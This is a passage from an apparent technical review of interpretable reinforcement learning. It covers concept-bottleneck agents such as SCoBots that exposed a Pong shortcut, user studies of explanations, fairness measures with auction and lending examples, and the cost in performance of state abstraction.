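Designers could freeze trained units to stop them changing, like the colour units in lavaland, but would have to recheck the labels whenever the agent started to visit new kinds of states. The layers above can still change, so the agent can start using a unit for something else even if the unit keeps its meaning. Repeating the fourth test after each round of training would reveal this, provided the designer has written down beforehand what the agent should do when the unit is overwritten.

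## Do named units help people find and correct faults?

An accurate label is useful only if a person can learn something from it. The clearest success so far is in Pong, one of the oldest tests of reinforcement learning, where an agent with named units revealed a fault that nobody had noticed in agents that played almost perfectly.

That agent comes from the 2024 paper *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in which Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues introduced Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots).

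### How a SCoBot chooses an action

A SCoBot first turns the latest frames of a game into a list of objects, each with a type, a current and a previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation. Fixed formulas then compute relations from this list, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects along one axis. The SCoBot chooses its action using only these named numbers.

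Delfosse and colleagues first use PPO to train a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to pick the action. Its hidden units have no names, so the researchers then distil the network into a decision tree that imitates its choices. The tree has no unnamed units between the relations and the action. In the game Skiing, for example, one path through the tree leads to "right" because the left flag of the next gate is more than 15 pixels away.

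A person can guide a SCoBot in two ways. One is pruning, which means removing objects, properties, relations or actions that seem irrelevant. The other is to add a reward computed from the relations:

extra reward = Σ α_g × g

Here g is the value of a relation and α_g is a weight the person chooses. If the weight on the vertical distance between paddle and ball is −0.01, a paddle 20 pixels above or below the ball loses 0.2 per step.

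### Scores in nine Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary image-based agents on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each, with three training runs per game. The table shows the average scores.

| Game | SCoBot, no guidance | SCoBot, guided | Image-based agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
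| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

The SCoBots paper concludes that its agents do at least as well as image-based agents in every game. This is roughly true without guidance, but the guided version did clearly worse in Boxing. For that game, the researchers had pruned the boxers' previous positions, so the agent could no longer detect how they were moving. That may explain the lower score. If so, people can harm an agent's performance by removing information they wrongly consider irrelevant.

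The image-based agents were also a weak baseline. They trained for only a tenth of the 200 million frames that researchers commonly use for these games. The same kind of agent scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo on an older version of the games, which doesn't randomly repeat the agent's previous action. SCoBots didn't play that version, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

### How a decision tree exposed a shortcut in Pong

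In Pong, the agent should move its paddle to where the ball will arrive. Delfosse and colleagues traced the unguided SCoBot's decisions through its tree and found that the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This strange rule worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their heights was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

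The researchers then tested the explanation by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and the image-based agents fell to the level of random play. Hiding the opponent would have made little difference if the agents had been following the ball.

The image-based agents had importance maps instead of a tree. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence an action. They highlighted the ball and both paddles but didn't show how the agent used each object. The highlights could come from an agent that sensibly aims away from its opponent, or from one that uses the opponent to locate the ball.

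To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. The retrained agent scored 17.5, about the same as before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. The first result guaranteed the second, because the agent's inputs no longer depended on whether the opponent was visible. The agent can therefore win without knowing where the opponent is, by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

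Correcting the fault doesn't require named units, since image-based agents also learn to play well if they train with the opponent hidden. But the idea of hiding the opponent came from the tree. Someone could also have found the fault by hiding each object in turn, but this is only practical in games with few objects, and nobody had done it.

### Corrections that came from added rewards

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who is meant to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. The fault lies in the game's reward, and anyone who watches the agent can see it.

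Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving up and for moving in the right direction along each floor. The guided SCoBot then completed the level, while the unguided SCoBot and the image-based agent did not. But the guidance also removed ten of the 18 actions, including every action that combines a punch with a movement, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The image-based agents also didn't receive the extra reward, which might have helped them just as much.

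In Skiing, the agent loses points every second and learns how many gates it missed only at the end of the run. Both the unguided SCoBot and the image-based agent did worse than random play. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they also added a reward for speed, it skied down through the gates. Its score of −6,530 is 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

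Pong is therefore the only one of the three games where reading the policy led to the correction. In Kangaroo and Skiing, the named relations made it easy to write a new reward, but people didn't need them to notice the problem. The first attempt in Skiing shows that a reward built from clearly named quantities can still encourage the wrong behaviour.

Extra reward can also speed up learning. In Pong, an untrained agent that moves at random scores a point about every 2,200 steps. A reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball reduced the interval to about 820 steps, and the resulting agents didn't rely on the opponent either.

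### What SCoBots need to work

All these SCoBots received their object lists from OCAtari, a program that reads positions directly from the game's memory. To imitate a less reliable source, Delfosse and colleagues dropped 5% of objects from the lists and shifted positions at random by a typical distance of three pixels. The agents still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the versions that choose actions with a neural network. A decision tree might be more sensitive to these errors, because a one-pixel shift can move a value across a threshold and change the action.

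The trees also depend on having the right relations. Without them, the tree version did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural version did clearly worse only in Seaquest. A neural unit with weights of 1 and −1 can compute the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle from their heights, but a tree can only compare one height at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many comparisons to determine which height is greater.

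Some games need concepts that describe more than pairs of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, the distance to a ghost is of limited use if a wall separates it from the player. Delfosse and colleagues list mazes as a problem for future work.

### Training from pixels

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) replaced OCAtari with a network that learns without labels to find objects in images. A clustering program sorts the objects into types, and a tracker matches them from one frame to the next. If-then rules replace the decision tree.

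The table shows their scores for the setting that worked best with learned objects and rules in each game. The highest possible scores are 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

| Source of objects | Action selector | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Images | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Images | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

An ordinary image-based agent scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. In Boxing, most of the drop in score came from finding the objects, and turning the network into rules lowered the score by another 13 points. In Pong, the full system came close to the ordinary agent in only one of four settings. The other three ended with scores between −7.6 and −3.2, meaning the agent lost more points than it won. Skiing did not reach the reinforcement learning stage. The object network often mistook trees for the skier,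 and the delayed reward would also have made training difficult.

Grandien and colleagues also concede that the rules are hard to read. There are many of them, their conditions are long, and when several rules with different actions apply at once, a vote decides. A shortcut like the one in Pong would be much harder to find in these rules than in a short path through a tree.

### Named inputs don't prevent shortcuts

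The unguided SCoBot learned to follow the wrong paddle even though everything it used had a clear name. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that named inputs can make this shortcut worse. They compared agents given a list of object properties with agents given ordinary images or images with everything except the objects blacked out. All the agents scored a perfect 21 in normal Pong.

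| Input | Opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | −4.4 | not reported |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| Images showing only the objects | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Separate black-and-white image for each type of object | 12.4 | 21.0 |

The agents with masked images had no named units but relied on the ball. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that this is because convolution combines nearby pixels, and the ball is next to the paddle when the paddle hits it. In a list of numbers, the ball's height and the opponent's height are equally easy to use. Masking didn't solve the problem in every game, though. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, changes to the cars' behaviour still caused large drops in score.

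The Pong correlation has also misled a method designed to find causes. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, used a program that searches for equations describing how the game's memory changes. It correctly identified the ball's speed, but also used it as the speed of the opponent's paddle. The two are usually equal, and this equation is simpler than the true rule. As with the hidden opponent, an intervention can test the guess that the readable model provides. Dillies and colleagues propose changing the ball's speed and checking whether the rule for the paddle changes with it.

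A concept's definition can also be at fault. In a simplified version of Kangaroo, *GRAIL* reports an average score of 3,683 for agents with concept definitions written by an expert and 1,112 for agents with definitions from GPT-4o. The score rose to 3,540 when training could adjust the definitions, with a loss that kept them tied to GPT-4o's concepts. A person couldn't tell from the concept names alone which of these agents had bad definitions.

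Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested how common shortcuts are by changing Atari games in ways that should make them easier or keep them about as hard. In one version of Freeway, all the cars stand still. Across about 30 variations of 17 games, every type of agent did worse than in the original games. SCoBots' performance dropped the least, by about 20%.

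People handled changes to the games better than the agents did. About 130 people (the paper gives both 128 and 134) each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation. Average human scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. Tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score in nine games. Colour changes barely affected the agents, as expected, since they receive lists of objects, but most gameplay changes caused large drops in score. This suggests that the Pong fault is one of many, and that most of the others remain in the agents even though their policies are readable.

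### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

Delfosse and colleagues themselves found and corrected the faults in SCoBots, without outside participants. They knew the games, the method and the kind of fault to look for, so their work does not show whether other people would have noticed the problem in the Pong tree.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, show how hard such a task can be with post-hoc explanations. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, and to lose a life as quickly as possible. For each explanation of an agent's behaviour, 100 participants had to pick the agent's goal from the four, so random guesses would be right about 25% of the time.

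| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Importance map | 22.5% |

Participants did clearly better than guessing only with the videos. With importance maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals, including "eat dots" for the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Participants were also overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. A study that only asks people whether named units help them would therefore give little evidence of whether the units do help.

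Towers and colleagues didn't test agents with named units. Their results support Delfosse and colleagues' distrust of importance maps, but they also suggest a demanding test for a readable policy, which should help people more than watching the agent play does.

### Explanations that taught people to play

In *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), participants watched an expert agent and received explanations in terms of concepts. In the board game Connect 4, an explanation might be that a move takes the centre or blocks an opponent's win. They played three scored games before this session and three after it, all without help. The study measured how much their average reward per move improved.

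A Connect 4 study split 75 people among five conditions. Those who received concept explanations improved more than those who saw no information about the agent's move, only the move, or the move with its estimated value. Explanations from a model that chose the wrong one about 14% of the time worked about as well as explanations from exact rules.

LunarLander was harder to explain. In a study of 105 people in seven conditions, ordinary concept explanations gave no significant benefit. They listed several reasons at every step, and some, such as reducing speed, applied almost all the time. People improved significantly more only when the explanations both left out the less urgent reasons and grouped repeated steps, as in "for the next four steps, alternate the left and right engines to reduce tilt".

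These results show that concepts can teach people about a game, but not that they help people find faults in an agent. Das and colleagues trained a separate model to match situations and moves with explanations, so the concepts weren't units that the agent used. Such a model could match a Pong agent's move with the explanation that it was moving its paddle to meet the ball, even if the agent had only followed its opponent. The participants also couldn't change any concepts, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out.

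### Letting people edit a teammate

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing corrections by outsiders. Fifty people played a cooking game with an AI teammate, four times in each of two kitchens. In most groups, the teammate's policy was a decision tree trained by reinforcement learning. The tree's inputs were named facts, such as what each player was holding, and its outputs were named actions, such as "get an onion".

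Each of the five groups had ten people. The first group could edit the tree between rounds by adding questions or changing actions. The second saw the tree after the teammate had retrained itself on their play. The third saw a fixed tree, and the fourth played with the same fixed tree without seeing it. The fifth had an ordinary neural network as its teammate.

In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those with a fixed tree and improved significantly over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass items to each other, editing had no significant advantage. Seeing a fixed tree gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen.

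That null result is weak evidence against readable policies in general. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trees were also tiny, with two final choices in one kitchen and three in the other, so people may have learned everything in them just by playing.

The neural network teammate did best in the forced-cooperation kitchen. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, it beat the unedited trees but did not significantly beat the edited ones. It had started ahead there, scoring 295 with a simulated partner compared with 171 for the tree, so editing made up part of a gap that the readable design had created. No group came near the 408 points scored by a simple hand-written strategy for cooperating.

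People who already knew about decision trees improved more. Ratings of the editing tool also varied widely, averaging 58 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 28. Paleja and colleagues conclude that the benefits may depend on a person's background. Volunteers in Silva and Gombolay's drone study wrote useful trees, but most were computer science students, so we can't tell from that study whether background matters.

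### What people do with a concept bottleneck

More studies have looked at classifiers, where people can see a concept's value and change it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that experts used about half of their interventions to correct errors and the rest to see how the model would respond. They intervened less over time, perhaps because they had learned how the model behaved. But they said they gave its predictions little weight, so understanding the model well may not have changed their decisions. Lay people with an accurate model used nearly three quarters of their interventions to switch a concept on or off and explore its effect.

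Judging such tools requires a comparison with people who have no AI support. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* criticizes two earlier experiments, one with lay people and one with people trained in dermatology, for leaving this group out. Without this comparison, a team's better results could come from the concepts or from having any help at all.

There is less evidence for reinforcement learning agents. In the LICORICE experiments, a program, not a person, restored the correct concept values. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that well-chosen concepts improve human–AI collaboration, but the collaboration involved making decisions together, not finding faults. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* identifies the most pressing research direction as studying whether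 people benefit from concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning.

In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants see situations from Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and predict which action the tree will choose. The study measures their accuracy, speed and trust. It uses only one tree and four trials, and following a tree correctly is easier than noticing that it relies on the wrong thing. Ringer and Tokic (2026) note in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees extracted from trained policies are often too large for people to understand reliably.

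The Pong agents would make a good test. Researchers could show people either the faulty agent or the corrected one, through its tree, an importance map or only a video, and ask whether it would still win if the opponent were invisible. The right answers are already known, and comparing the other groups with the video group would show how much the named units help.

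## Do readable networks make decisions fairer?

Tjoa and Guan give fairness, along with transparency, as a reason to replace unreadable networks. But a readable decision rule may treat participants differently, and a rule that treats everyone alike may still leave one group much worse off than another. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications and point out that a model can also meet every standard criterion for fair outcomes while reaching its decisions unfairly. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a network is readable, that its process is fair and that its outcomes are fair.

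### Defining a fair process and a fair outcome

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define fairness by how an agent chooses. If action a has at least as high a long-term value as action a′, the agent must be at least as likely to choose it:

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) ⇒ P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s)

Here Q* is the Q-value under the best possible policy. A firm that is learning whom to hire may therefore favour one group of applicants only if hiring from that group is better for the firm in the long run. The condition also applies during learning, because applicants whom the firm rejects then still miss out on a job.

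This can make learning extremely slow. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a row of 20 states, where "right" leads to the next state and "left" leads back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5, except the last, which may give 1. Until the agent has reached the last state, it has no evidence that "right" is better, so it must choose at random, and getting there takes about a million steps on average. Jabbari and colleagues also describe their condition as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. It would allow a firm to favour group A whenever A's applicants are better and to pick at random whenever B's applicants are better.

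Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, define fairness by results. Their condition, return parity, is

|η₀ − η₁| ≤ ε

where η₀ and η₁ are the expected returns of two groups and ε is the largest acceptable gap. In a recommendation system, for example, the return could be users' satisfaction over time. Return parity isn't always possible. Suppose one group starts in a state that pays 1 at every step, the other starts in a state that pays nothing, and no action leads from one state to the other. With γ at 0.9, the gap is 10 whatever the policy.

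### An auction for readable bidders

In Tjoa and Guan's fish auction, 64 bidders compete for a limited number of fish, and each submits a small network that bids on their behalf. A human mediator is supposed to read every network beforehand and reject any that would sabotage the auction, for example by faking low demand to bring the price down. The auction is an illustration, and the same approach could apply to sharing out resources or advertising time.

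Eight numbers describe a fish: its price, length, weight and gill colour, three subtype values, and the share of bidders who voted to buy in the previous round. Each network has four named units that take these numbers as input. The table leaves out network weights of about 0.001.

| Unit | What it responds to | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG | Price | 0.2 on price | 0 |
| SZ | Size | 0.5 each on length and weight | 0 |
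| LSR ("limited supply rush") | Demand | 1 on the share who voted to buy | 0 |
| ST | Subtype | 1/3 on each subtype value | −0.5 |

The price starts at 5, length and weight at about 1, and demand at 0.5. Each subtype value is 0.5 for the preferred subtype. The sums are about 1 for PG and SZ, 0.5 for LSR and 0 for ST. If the price rises to 6, the PG sum rises to 1.2. If one subtype value is −0.5, the ST sum falls to −0.33. With selective activation, as in the robot fish's food detectors, ST would be fully active at 0 and much less active at −0.33.

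The bidders also practically ignore gill colour, even though higher values mean a better fish. No unit gives it a weight of more than about 0.001. A mediator could notice this within minutes by reading the weights.

An output layer combines the four units into scores for "buy", "hold" (wait for a lower price) and "quit", and the bidder takes the action with the highest score. PG lowers the score for buying and SZ raises it. Tjoa and Guan vary the weights and biases at random so that some bidders are keener than others.

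After each round, the server compares the votes to buy with the number of fish left. If there are too many votes, it raises the price and sells nothing. If there are too few, it sells to those who voted to buy and lowers the price. If the numbers match, it sells all the remaining fish and the auction ends. The limit is 64 rounds, but the auctions ended sooner, often with a few fish unsold.

Each network also evaluates its own decisions as True or False. The PGL unit is active when the bidder holds at a high price, and the BC unit is active when the bidder buys at a low one. Both count towards True. The FQ ("false quitting") unit counts towards False when the bidder quits even though the fish's size, subtype and demand are favourable. Bidders can tune their networks with the self-reward loss during the first four rounds, but about a third don't.

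### What the auction tested

Tjoa and Guan ran each auction ten times and plotted average prices and sales at different levels of supply, but did not give the numbers in the text. With sensible bidders, prices were higher when there were fewer fish, and tuning strengthened this pattern. The share of fish sold changed almost linearly with supply.

In a further test, half the bidders were saboteurs who held in every round. The price pattern broke down, at a loss to the host, and sales levelled off when supply was high. Some limit on sales was inevitable. If each bidder buys at most one fish, the 32 honest bidders can buy at most 32, even when there are 48 fish. The saboteurs probably also made the honest bidders less inclined to buy, because the share of votes to buy could no longer exceed one half, which made the honest bidders' LSR units less active.

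Tjoa and Guan conclude that a host can avoid such losses by admitting only sensible, interpretable models. They simulated the harm done by bad bidders but not the screening meant to keep them out. In the runs with sensible bidders, a program filled the auction with sensible networks, and nobody had to read or reject any.

The saboteurs' strategy, "always hold", was also easy to read, because a mediator would see it as a very large bias on "hold". A bidder who holds until the price falls to 2 would be harder to detect. One such bidder does little harm, but 32 who had agreed on the same limit could push the price down, and each network would look sensible on its own. The judging module even counts holding at a high price as correct.

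The experiment also didn't measure fairness between bidders. The server applies the same rules to all of them, but Tjoa and Guan didn't divide the bidders into groups or compare who got the fish.

### A readable rule with an unequal result

A fully readable policy can be unfair. In a made-up example, a lender's network has two yes-or-no units, "steady income" and "five years at the same address". The "lend" output has a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1.5, so the lender approves a loan only if both are true.

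Two groups have 100 applicants each. In both groups, 60 people have a steady income, and these are exactly the people who would repay. In group A, 80% have lived at the same address for five years, compared with only 30% in group B, where more people rent. Income and address are unrelated within each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 60 |
| Get a loan | 48 | 18 |
| Share of those who would repay that get a loan | 80% | 30% |
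| Expected return, with one decision a year and γ = 0.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The return increases by 1 for each loan an applicant gets, so the gap in return parity is 3.0. The measure in the row above is similar to the long-term benefit rate, which compares the number of qualified people in each group with the number of them accepted over time (*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, 2024).

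An inspector could see that group membership isn't an input and that the network refuses a loan to someone with a steady income who has recently moved. The inspector might then suspect the address unit, but the weights don't show how many people in each group have moved or whether those who move are less likely to repay. In a town where 80% of both groups had a long-standing address, the same network would lend to 48 people in each. So nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the outcomes are equal.

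The policy also fails Jabbari and colleagues' test, since lending to people who would repay is worth more to the lender than refusing them. Detecting this also requires repayment data, which is hard to get for people who were refused. But with that data, the lender can easily correct a readable network. Changing the address weight to 0 and the bias to −0.5 gives each group 60 loans.

### Can a simple rule be less fair than a complex one?

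Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a rule can reduce equity as well as accuracy. Yet people often expect simple rules to be fairer because they are easier to check.

The proof concerns applicants from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Two people with the same features are equally qualified, whatever their group. Disadvantage means that the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises with every step up in qualification. A simple rule, such as a small decision tree, sorts people into categories by some of their features, ignores the rest, and rates everyone in a category at the category's average qualification. The proof also assumes that no two averages are equal by coincidence.

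The table fills in their example with illustrative numbers for 1,000 applicants and two tests. Only people who pass both tests are qualified, and the other three combinations of results have almost no value.

| Test 1 | Test 2 | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | 360 | 10 |
| Passed | Failed | 90 | 40 |
| Failed | Passed | 40 | 90 |
| Failed | Failed | 10 | 360 |

If a college has 100 places and breaks ties at random, it can expect these results:

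| Rule | Qualified people admitted | People admitted from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 only | 74 | 10 |
| Test 1, but D applicants who passed both tests go first | 76 | 17 |
| Test 1 and group membership | 80 | 0 |
| Both tests | 100 | 3 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has a more complex alternative that does at least as well on both measures, however many places there are, and better on both for at least one number of places. Here, moving ten people to the front of the queue is enough to produce such a rule.

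Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates an incentive to discriminate. Among people who passed test 1, 80% of group A are qualified but only 20% of group D. A college that sees only test 1 can therefore admit more qualified people by turning away everyone from D. If it sees both tests, group membership adds no information about who is qualified. They compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial gaps in callbacks to job applicants grew after policies stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

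The proof doesn't show that the most accurate rule is the most equitable. Using both tests admits fewer people from D than using test 1 alone. The rule that is both more accurate and more equitable than test 1 ranks a D applicant ahead of an A applicant with identical results. Anyone who thinks a fair process must ignore group membership would reject that rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that D might stand for geographic or educational disadvantage, which many admissions offices already consider.

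The improved rule also fits in one sentence, so it is still easy to read. The proof is therefore an argument against rules that lump different people together, not against readable rules in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that simplification is only one way to make a model interpretable, and that interpretable models may be easier to audit. They also take the measure of qualification as given. If managers had underrated employees from group D, a complex rule fitted to those ratings would reproduce the bias in more detail.

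The evidence from practice is mixed. The survey *SoK* (2023) reports that the trade-off between fairness and interpretability depends on the data. It adds that finding the best interpretable model under a fairness constraint is computationally hard, and that methods for making predictions fairer often transform the data into forms people can't read.

Concept bottlenecks can simplify in the same way. If the units are rounded to yes or no, the network gives the same output for all situations with the same concept values, and a value network trained on squared error learns their average return. A longer concept list groups fewer dissimilar people together. With a short list, leakage might also occur, where a unit such as "steady income" comes to carry information about group membership if membership helps predict what the list leaves out. This is an inference, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan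 didn't study neural networks, but it is a reason for auditors to test named units for information about group membership.

### Fairness in teams of agents

Experiments on fairness in reinforcement learning mostly measure outcomes. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader and asked whether they shared the captures evenly. They call a team fair if

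I(R; Z) = 0

where R is an agent's contribution to the team's reward and Z is its identity. In a simplified version, R records only whether a randomly chosen pursuer made the capture. If the same pursuer always does, I(R; Z) is 0.92 bits. If one makes 80% of captures and the others 10% each, it is 0.37 bits, and with equal shares it is 0.

When all three pursuers received the team's total reward, they learned to cooperate well enough to catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did. But one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it. Pursuers rewarded only for their own captures didn't learn to cooperate, and their success fell quickly once they were no faster than the evader.

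Grupen and colleagues spread the captures more evenly by giving all three agents the same policy weights, a method called Fair-E. If two agents swap places, they also swap actions, so neither can specialize. They prove that this makes I(R; Z) zero if the agents are equally capable and equally likely to start in any position. But with Fair-E, success drops sharply when the pursuers move at less than 0.9 times the evader's speed, because slow pursuers need different roles.

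A softer version, Fair-ER, lets each agent keep its own weights but penalizes it for choosing a different heading from its teammates. This made the team fairer with little or no loss of captures, as long as the pursuers had at least 0.8 times the evader's speed. Below that speed, strong penalties quickly reduced the number of captures. The fairness measure can also be misleading, because a team that never catches anything gets a perfect score.

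None of these pursuers has named units. Grupen's thesis covers concept bottleneck policies and fair teams in separate parts. The two could be combined, since overwriting concepts has already revealed which agents in a team specialize. But counting captures shows more directly whether one pursuer makes most of them. Named units would be more useful for finding out why, for example whether the herding agents depend on their teammate's position.

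Chi and colleagues narrowed the gap in returns between groups of users on two recommendation datasets while maintaining performance. Their method adjusts unnamed hidden features so that the policy receives more similar representations of the two groups' situations, which fits the survey's point that fairer methods can be harder to read. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, named criteria mostly kept gender stereotypes out of language models. This is a rare test of bias in a system with named parts, though those parts were in the reward model rather than units inside the agent.

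## What do named units cost in performance and design work?

Named units can lower an agent's reward when they leave out a concept the agent needs. Suppose the robot fish had a single unit, "food in view", in place of "food here" and "food there". The fish would get the same input whether the food was in its own cell, where it should eat, or further ahead, where it should move. Whichever action it chose would be wrong in one of those situations, and more training couldn't fix that.

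Named units also require people to choose the concepts, set weights or supply labels, and check that the resulting units mean what they should.

### How much a missing concept can cost

The loss depends on how different the merged situations are. The fish might have these Q-values, made up for illustration:

| Situation | Eat | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Food here | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Food ahead | 3.5 | 4.6 |
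| Difference | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The distance between two situations s and s′ is the largest difference for any action, which here is 1.5:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error, ε, is the largest distance between any two situations that have the same concept values. If ε is 0, those situations are interchangeable and the agent loses nothing by merging them. A large ε doesn't always mean a large loss. A starving fish and a slightly hungry one may have very different Q-values, but if both should eat, treating them alike does no harm.

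Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on the loss:

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V* is the value of a state under the best possible policy, V is its value under the best policy for the merged situations, and γ is the discount factor. In the proof, merging can shift a Q-value by up to ε at every future step, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ) after discounting. One action may then look too good by that amount and another too bad, so the agent may choose an action that is worse by 2ε/(1 − γ). It may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

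This limit is extremely loose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.02/0.0001 = 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the limit is twice the largest possible loss. Abel and colleagues note that the limit is meaningless once it reaches this maximum value, which for γ = 0.99 happens at ε = 0.005. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point out of 100, ε would have to be at most 0.00005.

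How much performance drops depends heavily on the task. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests in which a program computed the best Q-values and then merged states whose values were within ε of each other. In the Minefield task, this reduced the number of states while behaviour stayed very nearly optimal. In Taxi, where the agent has to reach a goal to earn anything, the number of states and the agent's performance were fairly stable up to ε = 0.02, and then both fell sharply. Once merging removes a distinction the agent needs to reach the goal, the agent gets no reward. A designer who removes concepts one by one may therefore see no drop in performance until one removal makes the task impossible.

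### Choosing concepts by the decisions they separate

*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang) uses abstraction error to choose concepts automatically. Its method, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), looks for concepts that distinguish situations that call for different actions.

In one example, an agent on a ring of four positions can step left, stay or step right. Acting in position 1 or 3 earns 1 point, and acting in the other two earns nothing. The designer may give the agent only one of two concepts, "the position is even" or "the position is divisible by 3".

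With the first concept, the agent can stay on odd positions and move off even ones, which is the best policy. With the second, it can recognize only position 3. It stays there, but must do the same thing in the other three positions, so the best it can do is keep walking until it reaches 3. The paper gives average returns of 9.5 and 9.1, which match a discount factor of 0.9 and equally likely starting positions:

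| Start | "Even" | "Divisible by 3", walking right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

The second agent's only mistake is to leave position 1 when it should stay. Positions 1 and 2 differ by 1.9 in the value of staying, so ε is 1.9 and the bound is 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380, but the largest actual loss from any start is 0.9.

Real concept lists are too long for trial and error. Choosing 11 of 44 concepts allows about 7.7 billion combinations, each of which would need its own trained policy. DRS instead solves an optimization problem:

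minimize Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

subject to

Σ xⱼ ≤ k

Y(s, s′) ≤ Σ xⱼ × [cⱼ(s) ≠ cⱼ(s′)]

Here xⱼ is 1 if the program selects concept j and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of concepts allowed. Y(s, s′) is 1 if the selection keeps situations s and s′ apart. The square bracket is 1 when concept j has different values in the two situations, so they count as separate only if at least one selected concept distinguishes them. The sum to be minimized is the total distance between the pairs that remain merged.

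The selection must also separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the trained policy takes different actions, and it must deal with the most distant pairs first. Raman and colleagues prove that the solution has the smallest possible abstraction error if ρ is 0 and the ordering requirement applies. In their experiments, however, they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the ordering requirement because it made the cart-pole agent worse. The proof therefore doesn't cover the version they tested.

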